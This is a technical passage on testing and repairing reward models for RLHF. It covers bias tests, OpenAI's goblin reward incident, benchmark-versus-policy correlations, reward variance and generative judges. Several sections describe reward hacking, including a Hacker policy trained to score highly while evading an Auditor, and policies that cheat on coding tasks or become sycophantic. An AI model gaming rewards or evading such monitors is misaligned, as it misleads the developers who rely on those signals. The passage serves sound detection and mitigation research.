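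A one-word factual error can barely change the score. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding an empty closing phrase to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

### Repairs that move the fault

Once a test has found a bias, a developer can sometimes remove it without retraining. Fein and colleagues averaged the lists of numbers that the scalar head takes as input, once over padded answers and once over concise ones, and used the difference as the direction that represents length. They then removed each response's component along that direction before computing its score. If the head gives the direction a weight of 0.5 and a padded answer's component is 2 larger than a concise one's, this lowers the padded answer's score by 1 point relative to the concise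 one's. The method reduced biases related to length, hedging and answer position, with no significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. It did not work well for sycophancy, which no single direction represents adequately.

Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter policy on a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, subtracting 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. Responses became shorter, as intended. They also became more confident in tone, and the policy answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, which measuring length alone would have missed. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change.

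Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a real repair from one that shifts the bias or lowers true quality. This holds even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set, because the damage appears in responses that only the optimised policy writes. They surveyed 30 published repair methods, and none came with enough evidence to rule out a shift in the bias. They recommend optimising at least two different starting policies against the repaired score, by best-of-n or by training, and reporting how length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness change.

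### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes how the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Nobody at OpenAI had thought to test whether a reward favoured these creatures. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked for them to be included in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases did not seem alarming at the time.

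Mentions of creatures increased even more with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in responses from Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's instructions asked for playful language. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding tool, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, though OpenAI does not report how much higher. The comparison used outputs as the model had written them, so those with either word may also have been more playful in other ways, which the reward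 was supposed to encourage.

Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but as creature words became more common with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. Some rewarded responses mentioned creatures, later versions mentioned them more often, and some of that output was reused as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the problem worse. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The wider investigation added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

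OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality, but it had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, banned talk of these and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

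A matched-pair test could have shown before training that the score rewarded mentions of goblins. A tester would replace "a little goblin of a bug" with "a little nuisance of a bug", leave the rest of the response unchanged and compare the scores. But someone would first have had to suspect that mentioning goblins affected the score.

A developer can count words in a best-of-n sweep without first suspecting a particular feature. Suppose they sample 64 responses to each of 500 playful prompts and keep the highest-scoring one for each. If 1% of all the responses mention goblins, about five of the 500 winners should mention them by chance. Twenty would be a clear warning, even if the developer were checking 10,000 words at once. They can count phrases, openings and formatting the same way. These counts would miss a word too rare to appear in the sample, and they couldn't predict the spread to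 other personalities. To detect that spread, the developer would need a short trial run of policy training, with counts taken with and without the Nerdy instructions.

### Automated searches

Language models can suggest features for a tester to check. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses, then filtered them by testing altered versions of the text. The process produced six suspected shortcuts, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Further training on data built from these shortcuts made three reward models more resistant to superficial cues.

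Other methods search for the misjudged responses themselves. REFORM, introduced in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), uses the reward model to guide this search. It starts with a policy trained to write good responses. At each step, it lists the most likely next tokens and favours the one that gives the text so far the lowest reward. The result should be a good response with an unfairly low score. To find bad responses with high scores, REFORM uses a policy trained on swapped preference labels and favours the token that gives the highest reward.

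REFORM applies this search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work had found to be especially influential. It keeps a new response only if the reward model ranks it incorrectly against the other response in the original pair. It then adds the corrected pair to the data and retrains the reward model. On two safety datasets, the retrained models were generally more robust to padding, repetition and misspelling, but not to capital letters. Their accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell slightly, and the policies trained with them were about as good as those trained with the original models, or somewhat better.

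In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two models against each other, using a frozen reward model. The Hacker is a policy that learns to get high scores without being detected by the Auditor. The Auditor is a small classifier that uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a response is genuinely good, and it trains on the new exploits the Hacker finds. A developer can run this process before any real policy update and read the Hacker's responses.

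The Auditor can then adjust the reward during policy training by multiplying each score by its estimated probability raised to a chosen power. With a power of 2, a score of 4 becomes 3.24 if the probability is 0.9 and 0.16 if it is 0.2. This works only for positive scores, because a suspicious response with a score of −4 and a probability of 0.2 would rise to −0.16. A developer whose scores can be negative has to shift them above zero first.

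In tests on sycophancy, length and cheating on coding tasks, this method reduced exploitation more than KL penalties, ensembles or retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses, while keeping the policies as useful or making them more so. The Auditor could tell exploits from good responses even when their rewards were almost the same. Exploits also carried over between tasks. A Hacker trained only to cheat at coding became more sycophantic, which is a reason to check features that seem unrelated to the one under test. An Auditor trained on sycophancy was good at detecting padding but much worse at detecting cheating on code.

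A search that finds no failures is only weak evidence that the reward model has none. REFORM searches only among likely next tokens, and Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that no search of this kind can generate every failure. REFORM also only finds examples, so someone still has to work out what the misjudged responses have in common.

Both methods also rely on the preference data to define a good response. REFORM assumes that a policy trained on the data writes good responses, and the Auditor learns what is genuine mainly from responses that raters preferred. Beigi and colleagues therefore list faults in the preference data among the failures their method may miss. For example, if raters favored responses that mention goblins, both methods could treat mentioning goblins as a sign of quality.

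## Whether benchmark scores predict the trained policy, from 2024

The surest way to test a reward model is to train a policy on it and have people judge the result, but few teams have the resources to do this for every candidate. Running a public benchmark instead takes only minutes. If benchmark scores predicted the quality of the trained policy, a developer choosing among ten reward models could skip most of the training runs.

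The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released RewardBench, the first reward model benchmark with a public leaderboard, on 20 March 2024. Ai2's launch announcement, *RewardBench* (2024), noted that few systematic evaluations of reward models existed. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) explains that the available test sets came from earlier RLHF projects, where disagreement among raters limited accuracy to between 60% and 70%, and that several newer preference datasets had no test set.

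RewardBench instead pairs responses that differ in a way someone can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact. Its 2,985 comparisons cover ordinary chat (358), trick questions and subtly different instructions (456), safety (740), and code and mathematics (1,431). The safety part penalises reward models for favouring either needless refusals or harmful answers. The first evaluation covered more than 80 models, and the best averaged about 91% over the four parts.

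### Accuracy against the quality of the policy

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used simulated preferences to test the link between benchmark scores and the trained policy. They fitted ten reward models to the same data, reversing a different share of the labels each time. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairings. They optimised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against each reward model, by best-of-n and by PPO without a KL penalty.

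They measured success as the share of the possible gain that the policy achieved. Suppose optimising against the gold model itself raises the average gold score from 1.0 to 3.0, and optimising against a proxy raises it to 2.2. The policy trained against the proxy has then achieved 0.6 of the possible gain.

A proxy's accuracy on RewardBench had a correlation of 0.75 with this share under best-of-n and 0.64 under PPO. The paper calls the link weak, which is too harsh for correlations this high, though 0.64 leaves about 59% of the variation unexplained. Reward models with similar accuracy led to policies of quite different quality. The design also favoured accuracy as a predictor, because the models differed only in how many of their training labels were wrong, while reward models on a public leaderboard also differ in size, data and starting network.

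Expected calibration error barely predicted results, with rank correlations of 0.17 under best-of-n and 0.06 under PPO. Testing five responses per prompt instead of two helped slightly, raising accuracy's rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 under best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 under PPO. Comparisons between middling and poor responses best predicted best-of-n results, while comparisons between excellent and middling responses best predicted PPO results, because PPO pushes the policy further toward high-quality responses. Accuracy on prompts in one subject was a poor predictor of PPO results in the same subject. In mathematics, the correlation was 0.61 under best-of-n but only 0.15 under PPO.

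Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy should predict when the only errors are random noise of the kind that Gao and colleagues had analysed. The share of a gain in score that is real then depends on accuracy alone:

real share = sin²(π × (accuracy − 0.5))

About 35% of the gain is real at 70% accuracy, 65% at 80%, and 90% at 90%. The best-of-n results included outliers that this formula can't explain. Quality hardly fell with one gold model, however far the team pushed the selection, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy, including some of similar accuracy. Errors that raise the score while lowering quality would produce such a fall, and an accuracy figure doesn't distinguish them from other errors.

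*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the general problem and shows that low training error does not guarantee low regret, which is the shortfall of the trained policy against the best one available. For example, suppose every response to a prompt deserves a score of 0, except one harmful response that deserves far less. The reference policy produces the harmful response once in a thousand samples, and the reward model wrongly gives it 10 but scores all the others correctly. Comparisons drawn from the reference policy would almost never include the harmful response, so measured accuracy would be close to perfect. Under a KL penalty with β at 1, the policy that is optimal for this reward model multiplies the odds of that response by e^10, or about 22,000, and produces it roughly 96% of the time.

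### A test with human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, replaced the simulated judge with people. They generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and scored all 128,000 with each of nine general-purpose reward models that had high RewardBench scores. For every prompt, the top-scoring response became the chosen one, and a response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The team used the same random ranks for all nine models. They then trained nine copies of the policy with DPO, differing only in which reward model had labelled the data.

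Users of Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the resulting policies over six days in September 2024. The margin of error on the Arena scores is about 10 points. The middle column below gives each reward model's accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in a separate test.

| Reward model | Accuracy on correctness | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
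| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (the starting policy) | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

The best reward model raised the policy's score by 38 points, enough to win about 55% of comparisons with the starting policy. Four of the nine, including the largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced no improvement that voters could detect. Across the nine, reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce slightly worse policies. Frick and colleagues had deliberately left out bad reward models, so this result does not show that RewardBench fails to tell good ones from bad. When scores are this close, differences in style or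 training data can easily outweigh differences in accuracy.

The team built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, from 16,038 earlier Arena votes and 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, which a program could check for correctness. Plain accuracy on the votes was the best predictor of the Arena scores. A reward model's ability to rank 20 well-known chatbots correctly predicted almost nothing about those scores, perhaps because averaging over thousands of responses hides the mistakes on single pairs that a policy learns from.

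Low scores were more informative than average ones. When Frick and colleagues ranked reward models by a score close to their worst across categories such as coding and hard prompts, the correlation with the Arena scores rose to 0.80. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any one area.

The benchmark's headline correlation is 0.77, but with only nine models, the 95% range runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many combinations of measure and subject on the same nine policies, which tends to inflate the best result. The votes in the benchmark and the votes on the policies both came from Arena, so the correlation will probably be weaker for a developer whose users differ from Arena's. The experiment used DPO on responses sampled once, before training, which gave the policies less opportunity than PPO would to exploit errors in the reward.

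### RewardBench 2

In June 2025, Ai2 released *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder version of RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished requests from real users, and the team checked that none overlapped with 20 widely used tests of language models. In five of the six domains, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on the original.

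| Domain | Prompts | How the wrong responses fail |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors, some of them planted |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | They reach a wrong answer |
| Safety | 450 | They mishandle a risky request |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | Several answers are right, and the rest are simply false |

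In the instruction-following domain, the same model wrote all four responses to each prompt. If different models had written them, a reward model might reasonably prefer an excellent response that broke the prompt's constraint to a poor one that kept it.

The Ties domain tests the size of score gaps. A typical prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. Suppose a reward model gives red 4.0, green 3.6, violet 3.1 and brown 1.5. It passes both parts of the test, because every right answer beats the wrong one and the gap between violet and brown (1.6) is larger than the spread among the right answers (0.9). If brown scored 2.6, the order would still be correct, but the gap between violet and brown would shrink to 0.5, less than the spread among the right answers. A policy trained on those scores would get a stronger push towards always answering "red" than towards answering correctly.

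Leading models score around 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is first in the paper's own ranking, with an average of 84.1. It scored 98.4 on focus but only 66.3 on precise instructions.

Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models, partly to test the usual practice of making a single pass over the data. In one configuration, a second pass raised the benchmark score from 60.0 to 63.5, and a third lowered it to 61.9. With a learning rate nearly seven times as high, each extra pass lowered the score, from 55.6 to 52.9 and then to 49.8. Two passes are therefore worth trying at a modest learning rate.

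### Best-of-n and PPO give different answers

RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The reward models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores, and the benchmark's factuality domain was the most informative. The responses came from Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. The team chose it because stronger models answered too many questions correctly in all 16 attempts, so the choice of response made little difference. The correlation was therefore measured on a policy with plenty of room to improve.

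The PPO results looked nothing like this. The team trained the same starting policy on 17 reward models and averaged its results over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a DPO-trained version of it scored 60.3. (The best-of-16 column uses a different set of tests, so it can't be compared directly with the last one.)

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
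|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on the policy's own model line, with matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but fitted to reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Own model line, fitted only to other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine models in the first row, a 19-point difference in benchmark score made no visible difference to the policy. The correlation between benchmark score and policy performance is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine models. Across all 17 models the correlation is 0.72, but it drops to 0.21 when the worst reward model, which scored 6.1, is removed.

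The last row shows the risk of picking a reward model from a leaderboard. Its three reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16, yet PPO on them improved the policy by at most 2.3 points, against roughly 6 for the nine matched models. Loosening the KL penalty did not close the gap. Scores on RM-Bench, the first RewardBench and Frick's benchmark showed the same pattern.

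Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. The mismatch was subtle, since Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a tokenizer and descend from the same pretrained Llama model, but differ in their later training. Two of the nine matched reward models were built on a later version of Tülu that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and they worked about as well as those built on the exact starting policy.

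It is unclear why this matters so much. The team found that reward models tend to rank text from their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models do, so a Llama-based one may push a Tülu policy towards a style that doesn't suit it. But only three reward models had this mismatch, and the human votes suggest that a mismatch isn't always harmful, since InternLM2-7B, which belongs to a different model family, gave Frick and colleagues one of their best Llama policies. DPO on a fixed set of responses may be less sensitive to a mismatch than PPO. Matched lineage is a sensible default for PPO, but someone needs to test more combinations before it can be treated as a rule.

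*RewardBench 2* recommends training one's own starting model with the data and settings of a high-scoring reward model, instead of downloading that reward model.

### Accurate scores that are too close together

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why accuracy and PPO results can diverge. Accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher, but policy training also needs the scores to differ by enough to move the policy. The relevant quantity is the variance of the scores across the responses the policy tends to write to a given prompt.

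In plain policy-gradient training, a response gets a push proportional to its probability times the distance of its score from the average. When all the likely responses score nearly the same, every push is tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that the pushes can't grow quickly later on either, and that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average variance)^(−1/3).

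If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound holds for both the true reward and the proxy, however accurate the reward model is.

An invented case with four responses, each of which the policy writes a quarter of the time, shows the effect:

| Response | True quality | Reward model P | Reward model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| B | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0 |
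| C | 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0.00 | 0.4 |

P ranks all six pairs correctly. Q ranks only the three pairs that include A correctly, so its accuracy is 50%. The variance of the scores is 0.000125 for P and 0.14 for Q. The push on response A is 0.25 × (0.03 − 0.015) = 0.00375 under P and 0.25 × (1.0 − 0.4) = 0.15 under Q, which is 40 times larger. If the policy stores one adjustable number per response and takes one step of size 1, average quality rises from 1.50 to 1.503 under P and to 1.55 under Q.

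The second theorem generalises this case. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and an almost entirely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate model does this by scoring one good response far above everything else. The third theorem shows that changing the policy can reverse which of two reward models works better. If a second policy almost never writes A, the only large score that Q gives is irrelevant, and training on Q drives that policy towards D, the worst response.

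Multiplying P's scores by 40 would fix the problem in this example, which is why Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing variances. A harder case is a reward model whose scores span ten points across a benchmark but only 0.03 points across the policy's own responses. Standard GRPO would enlarge those small gaps, along with any errors in them. The theorems concern exact gradients and very small steps. The second and third also assume a policy with a separate parameter for every response, as in the example, whereas real language models share parameters across responses.

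Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using ArmoRM as a stand-in for the true reward. They fitted five reward models, varying the share of comparisons whose responses came from the starting policy. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Variance on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
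|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, one fitted model even worked better than the true reward. It later lost that lead because gains from fitted models levelled off sooner and could reverse through reward hacking. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, a negative correlation with accuracy, and a correlation of 0.94 with the average of the two.

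Much of the negative correlation comes from the squeezed model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together, so the experiment can't separate their effects there. It does clearly show the danger of testing on other models' text. The reward model with no comparisons from the policy scored best of the five on that text, but such models turned out to be poor ones to train a policy on.

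A second experiment used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several Pythia and Llama policies each. The best reward model differed between policies. The one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it increased the reward it assigned the most, but true quality did not rise correspondingly, because high variance speeds up training toward higher rewards whether or not they reflect quality.

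### Benchmarks designed around overoptimisation

If a best-of-n sweep reveals more than a benchmark, a benchmark might be built to imitate the sweep. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) first condensed the sweep into one number, γ. They plotted the proxy and true rewards against d, the square root of the KL divergence, and divided the area between the two curves by the area under the true one. A perfect reward model would have a γ of 0. If the true curve is d(1 − 0.25d) and the proxy curve is d(1 − 0.1d), the area between them up to d = 2 is 0.40 and the area under the true curve is 1.33, so γ is 0.3.

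The team measured γ for 14 reward models on 500 mathematics problems, where a correct answer settles what the true reward is. It predicted results well, accounting for over 70% of the variation after PPO. One measurement took more than 500,000 responses, so the team looked for a cheaper test that would track γ, and tried 16 designs. These are four of them, with the share of variation in γ that each accounted for when the policy was a mathematics specialist:

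| Right answers | Wrong answers | Share of variation in γ |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from an unaligned GPT-4, as in RewardBench | 3% |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one answer in different styles | 21% |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | 94% |

The first design fails largely because the correct and incorrect solutions look so different. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and skipped steps, while the machine-written ones averaged 407, so a reward model could separate right from wrong without evaluating the mathematics. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* had likewise found that RewardBench scores were only weakly related to the performance of optimised policies in mathematics, while scores on a benchmark that compares one correct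 solution with many wrong ones were strongly related to it. RM-Bench restyles a single answer, which exposes a bias towards style but covers too few kinds of mistake to predict overoptimisation.

Kim and colleagues then encountered Goodhart's law themselves. Designs that tracked γ more closely predicted PPO results better, but only up to a point. One design, with a figure of about 0.9 for tracking γ, accounted for 74% of the variation in results after PPO, while another that tracked γ less closely accounted for over 83%. They recommend monitoring γ when designing a benchmark instead of maximising agreement with it. The evidence outside mathematics is more limited. In a test with nine reward models, the mixed-source design predicted best-of-16 results in code and safety better than both older benchmarks, but the safety results were unstable because a language model had judged them.

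### What a public score is still good for

Benchmarks are quick to run and can help rule out bad reward models and choose one for selecting samples. RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes on a reward model with 8 billion parameters. In Ai2's experiment, PPO on the three lowest-scoring reward models either did little for the policy or ruined it, and the benchmark would have flagged all three. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Lambert defends using such scores to choose a reward model for selecting among samples or filtering data, where results do follow the benchmark. For selection, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

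Malik and colleagues describe a good benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient for RLHF. A developer can therefore use benchmark scores to cut a list of twenty candidate reward models to five. To choose among the five, the developer needs to test them on responses from the policy it will train, using the training prompts.

### Measurements on the policy itself

Sampling 16 responses to each of 500 training prompts gives 8,000 texts, enough for most of what follows.

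The developer first measures accuracy by having people compare pairs of these responses and reporting how often each reward model's preferences match theirs, overall and in the worst category. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from drawing test responses from the policy's own model, which seems to contradict Razin's results. This is probably because Wen's ten reward models were all trained on the same comparisons, with only the label noise varying. Unlike most leaderboard candidates, they therefore didn't differ in how closely their training data resembled the policy's writing.

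Measuring the spread of scores requires no labels. For each prompt, a program computes the standard deviation of the scores over the 16 responses. It then averages these across prompts and divides by the standard deviation of the same model's scores on a shared reference set. Suppose one candidate has a spread of 0.2 on the policy's responses and 2.0 on the reference set, and another has 0.9 and 1.5. The ratios are 0.1 and 0.6, so the first candidate barely separates the policy's responses. A developer should also count the prompts where the spread is close to zero, because training will make little progress on those even if the average is adequate. A large ratio counts in a candidate's favour only if the candidate is also accurate on the same responses.

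Both figures might still have missed the lineage problem, because Ai2's mismatched reward models picked well among the policy's responses and failed only under PPO. The remaining test is a short PPO run with each of the last two or three candidates, using the same prompts and settings, after which people or an independent judge compare the results. At least one candidate should be a reward model trained from the policy's own starting network.

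## Reward models that write out their judgement, from 2024

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary last layer and writes out its judgement as text, whereas a scalar head gives a score without a reason. The model reads the prompt and one or more responses, writes criteria or a critique, and ends with a score or a choice, which a small program extracts. Developers were already prompting general chatbots to judge this way in 2023, and in 2024 several teams began training models for it. Some of these were hybrids, such as CLoud, which writes a critique and then uses a scalar head to produce the score.

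*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a reward model that DeepSeek built on Google's Gemma-2-27B. The model first writes "principles", which are criteria suited to the prompt. It then criticises each response against them and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Suppose a user wants vaccines explained to a child. The model might write that accuracy and simple wording matter most, note that the second response never explains "antibody", and score the two responses 8 and 5. The model can score one response, a pair or a larger group, whereas a pairwise model only picks the better of two.

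The principles a model judges by affect its verdicts. On RewardBench's harder chat comparisons, the original Gemma model was right 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles that GPT-4o wrote and the team filtered. The team kept only principles that led to the correct verdict, which required knowing the answers in advance. The 68.0% therefore shows how much good principles could help, but a developer should not expect the same accuracy on new prompts.

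### Training on verdicts

Ordinary preference comparisons are enough to train a generative reward model, because a program can check the model's verdict against the label. DeepSeek's team first had an older model write three evaluations of each item. They discarded evaluations that contradicted the label, dropped items that the older model always got right, and trained the new model to imitate the remaining evaluations.

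The team then trained the reward model with reinforcement learning, using the model itself as the policy. It wrote four evaluations of each comparison. An evaluation earned +1 if it scored the labelled best response higher than every other response, and −1 otherwise. Scores of 7 and 6 in the right order earned the same +1 as 10 and 1, while a tie at 7 earned −1. GRPO then made the whole text of a successful evaluation more likely, including its principles and critique. The team needed a fairly strong KL penalty, because with a weak one the model's performance collapsed on some kinds of comparison.

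This rule doesn't use the size of the score gap, so a gap of 2 doesn't imply an 88% chance that people prefer the higher-scored response, as it would under the Bradley–Terry model. To get probabilities, a developer has to fit the relation between score gaps and people's choices on held-out comparisons.

### From pairwise verdicts to rewards

GRPO can use scores from 1 to 10 directly, but a pairwise model's verdicts need converting. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, do this with a double-elimination tournament among the eight responses to a prompt. A response leaves after its second loss, and its final rank sets its reward:

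reward = 1 − (rank − 1) / 7

The winner gets 1, the runner-up 0.86 and the last response 0. Every response except the winner has to lose twice, so a tournament takes 14 or 15 comparisons, whereas judging every pair would take 28.

Ranking the responses discards how much they differ in quality. After GRPO's rescaling, the top-ranked of eight responses always gets about +1.5 and the bottom-ranked about −1.5. If all eight are almost equally good, their order mostly reflects noise in the judgements, but the policy update is just as large as when they differ widely.

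### What the export must now contain

Freezing the parameters no longer fixes the score, because the same network gives different verdicts under different instructions. The exported reward model also has to include:

- the judging prompt, word for word, with the place where each response goes
- the criteria, or the instruction to write them
- the decoding settings, such as temperature (which controls how random the choice of tokens is) and maximum length
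- the number of samples, the order of responses in each, and the rule for combining the results
- the rule that reads the verdict, including what it returns for a tie or an unreadable judgement

In EnGRICH, the model writes its critique in one labelled field and its verdict, a single letter A or B, in another. It uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and stops at 2,048 tokens. If the critique reaches this limit, the output has no verdict, and a carelessly written program might take a letter from the critique instead.

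The parity test also depends on the decoding method. The fitting code and the training system should give the same verdict nearly every time with greedy decoding, but with random sampling the developer has to compare how often each one chooses a given response. If the fitting code chooses response A in 70 of 100 samples, a training system that runs the model correctly should usually choose it in 57 to 83 of 100.

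### Swapping the order

Unlike a scalar reward model, one that reads two responses together may favour a position. To test for this, a developer judges every pair twice, with the responses swapped the second time. Suppose 100 pairs with human labels give these results:

| The reward model chooses | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The response people preferred, in both orders | 60 |
| The other response, in both orders | 12 |
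| Whichever response comes first | 20 |
| Whichever response comes second | 8 |

Measured accuracy is 60 + 20 = 80% if the test set always lists the preferred response first, and 68% if it always lists that response second. The verdict depends on order in 28% of pairs. On the other 72%, the model is right 83% of the time.

Real differences can be much larger. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one trained generative reward model, RRM-7B, scored 75.8% on an instruction-following test in the original order and 29.6% with every pair swapped, so it must have chosen the same position in both orders for at least 46% of the pairs. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four general models on 1,200 pairs each and found that between 24% and 53% of forced choices depended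 on order.

A model can choose the first and second responses equally often and still be influenced by their order. In the invented example, it could favour whichever response came first in 14 pairs and whichever came second in another 14, and the average would show no bias. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-4.1-mini. Across 29 questions, the model showed no significant overall preference for the first response, but order had a significant effect on 24 of them.

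Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, combine the verdicts from the two orders. If the verdicts agree, that verdict stands. If one is a tie, the other decides, and if they contradict each other, the result is a tie. This would turn 28 of the 100 invented pairs into ties, which is safer than rewarding a response for its position, but the policy would learn nothing from those pairs. Some of the lost verdicts would have been well founded. *Tampered ML* (October 2026), a study of how models judge machine learning research, reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 chose the sound design in only one order, it had still identified the real flaw in 92% of cases.

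According to the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the order of two responses affects the judgement most when they are close in quality, as a policy's own samples often are. The swap test should therefore use samples from the policy. Randomising the order while training the reward model also helps reduce this effect, and DeepSeek's team shuffled the responses before each judgement.

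### Repeating the judgement

The verdict can change each time the model samples a new critique, so a developer should run the model several times on a few hundred pairs and measure how often this happens. Voting across samples reduces only the random part of the error. If a model has a 70% chance of being right on every pair, independently in each sample, a majority vote of five samples is right 84% of the time. If it is always right on 70% of pairs and always wrong on the rest, voting leaves accuracy at 70%.

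DeepSeek-GRM adds up the scores from its samples, which also makes them finer-grained. Two responses that both score 8 in one sample might total 31 and 29 over four. Its average benchmark score rose from 67.9 with one random sample to 70.6 with eight, but only to 71.0 with 32, so most of the remaining errors recur across samples. A single greedy judgement scored 69.9, only 0.7 points below eight samples. Filtering the samples with a second model helped more. The filter is a scalar reward model, also built on Gemma-2-27B, trained to predict whether an evaluation is correct. Summing only the half of the 32 samples that it rated highest raised the score to 72.8.

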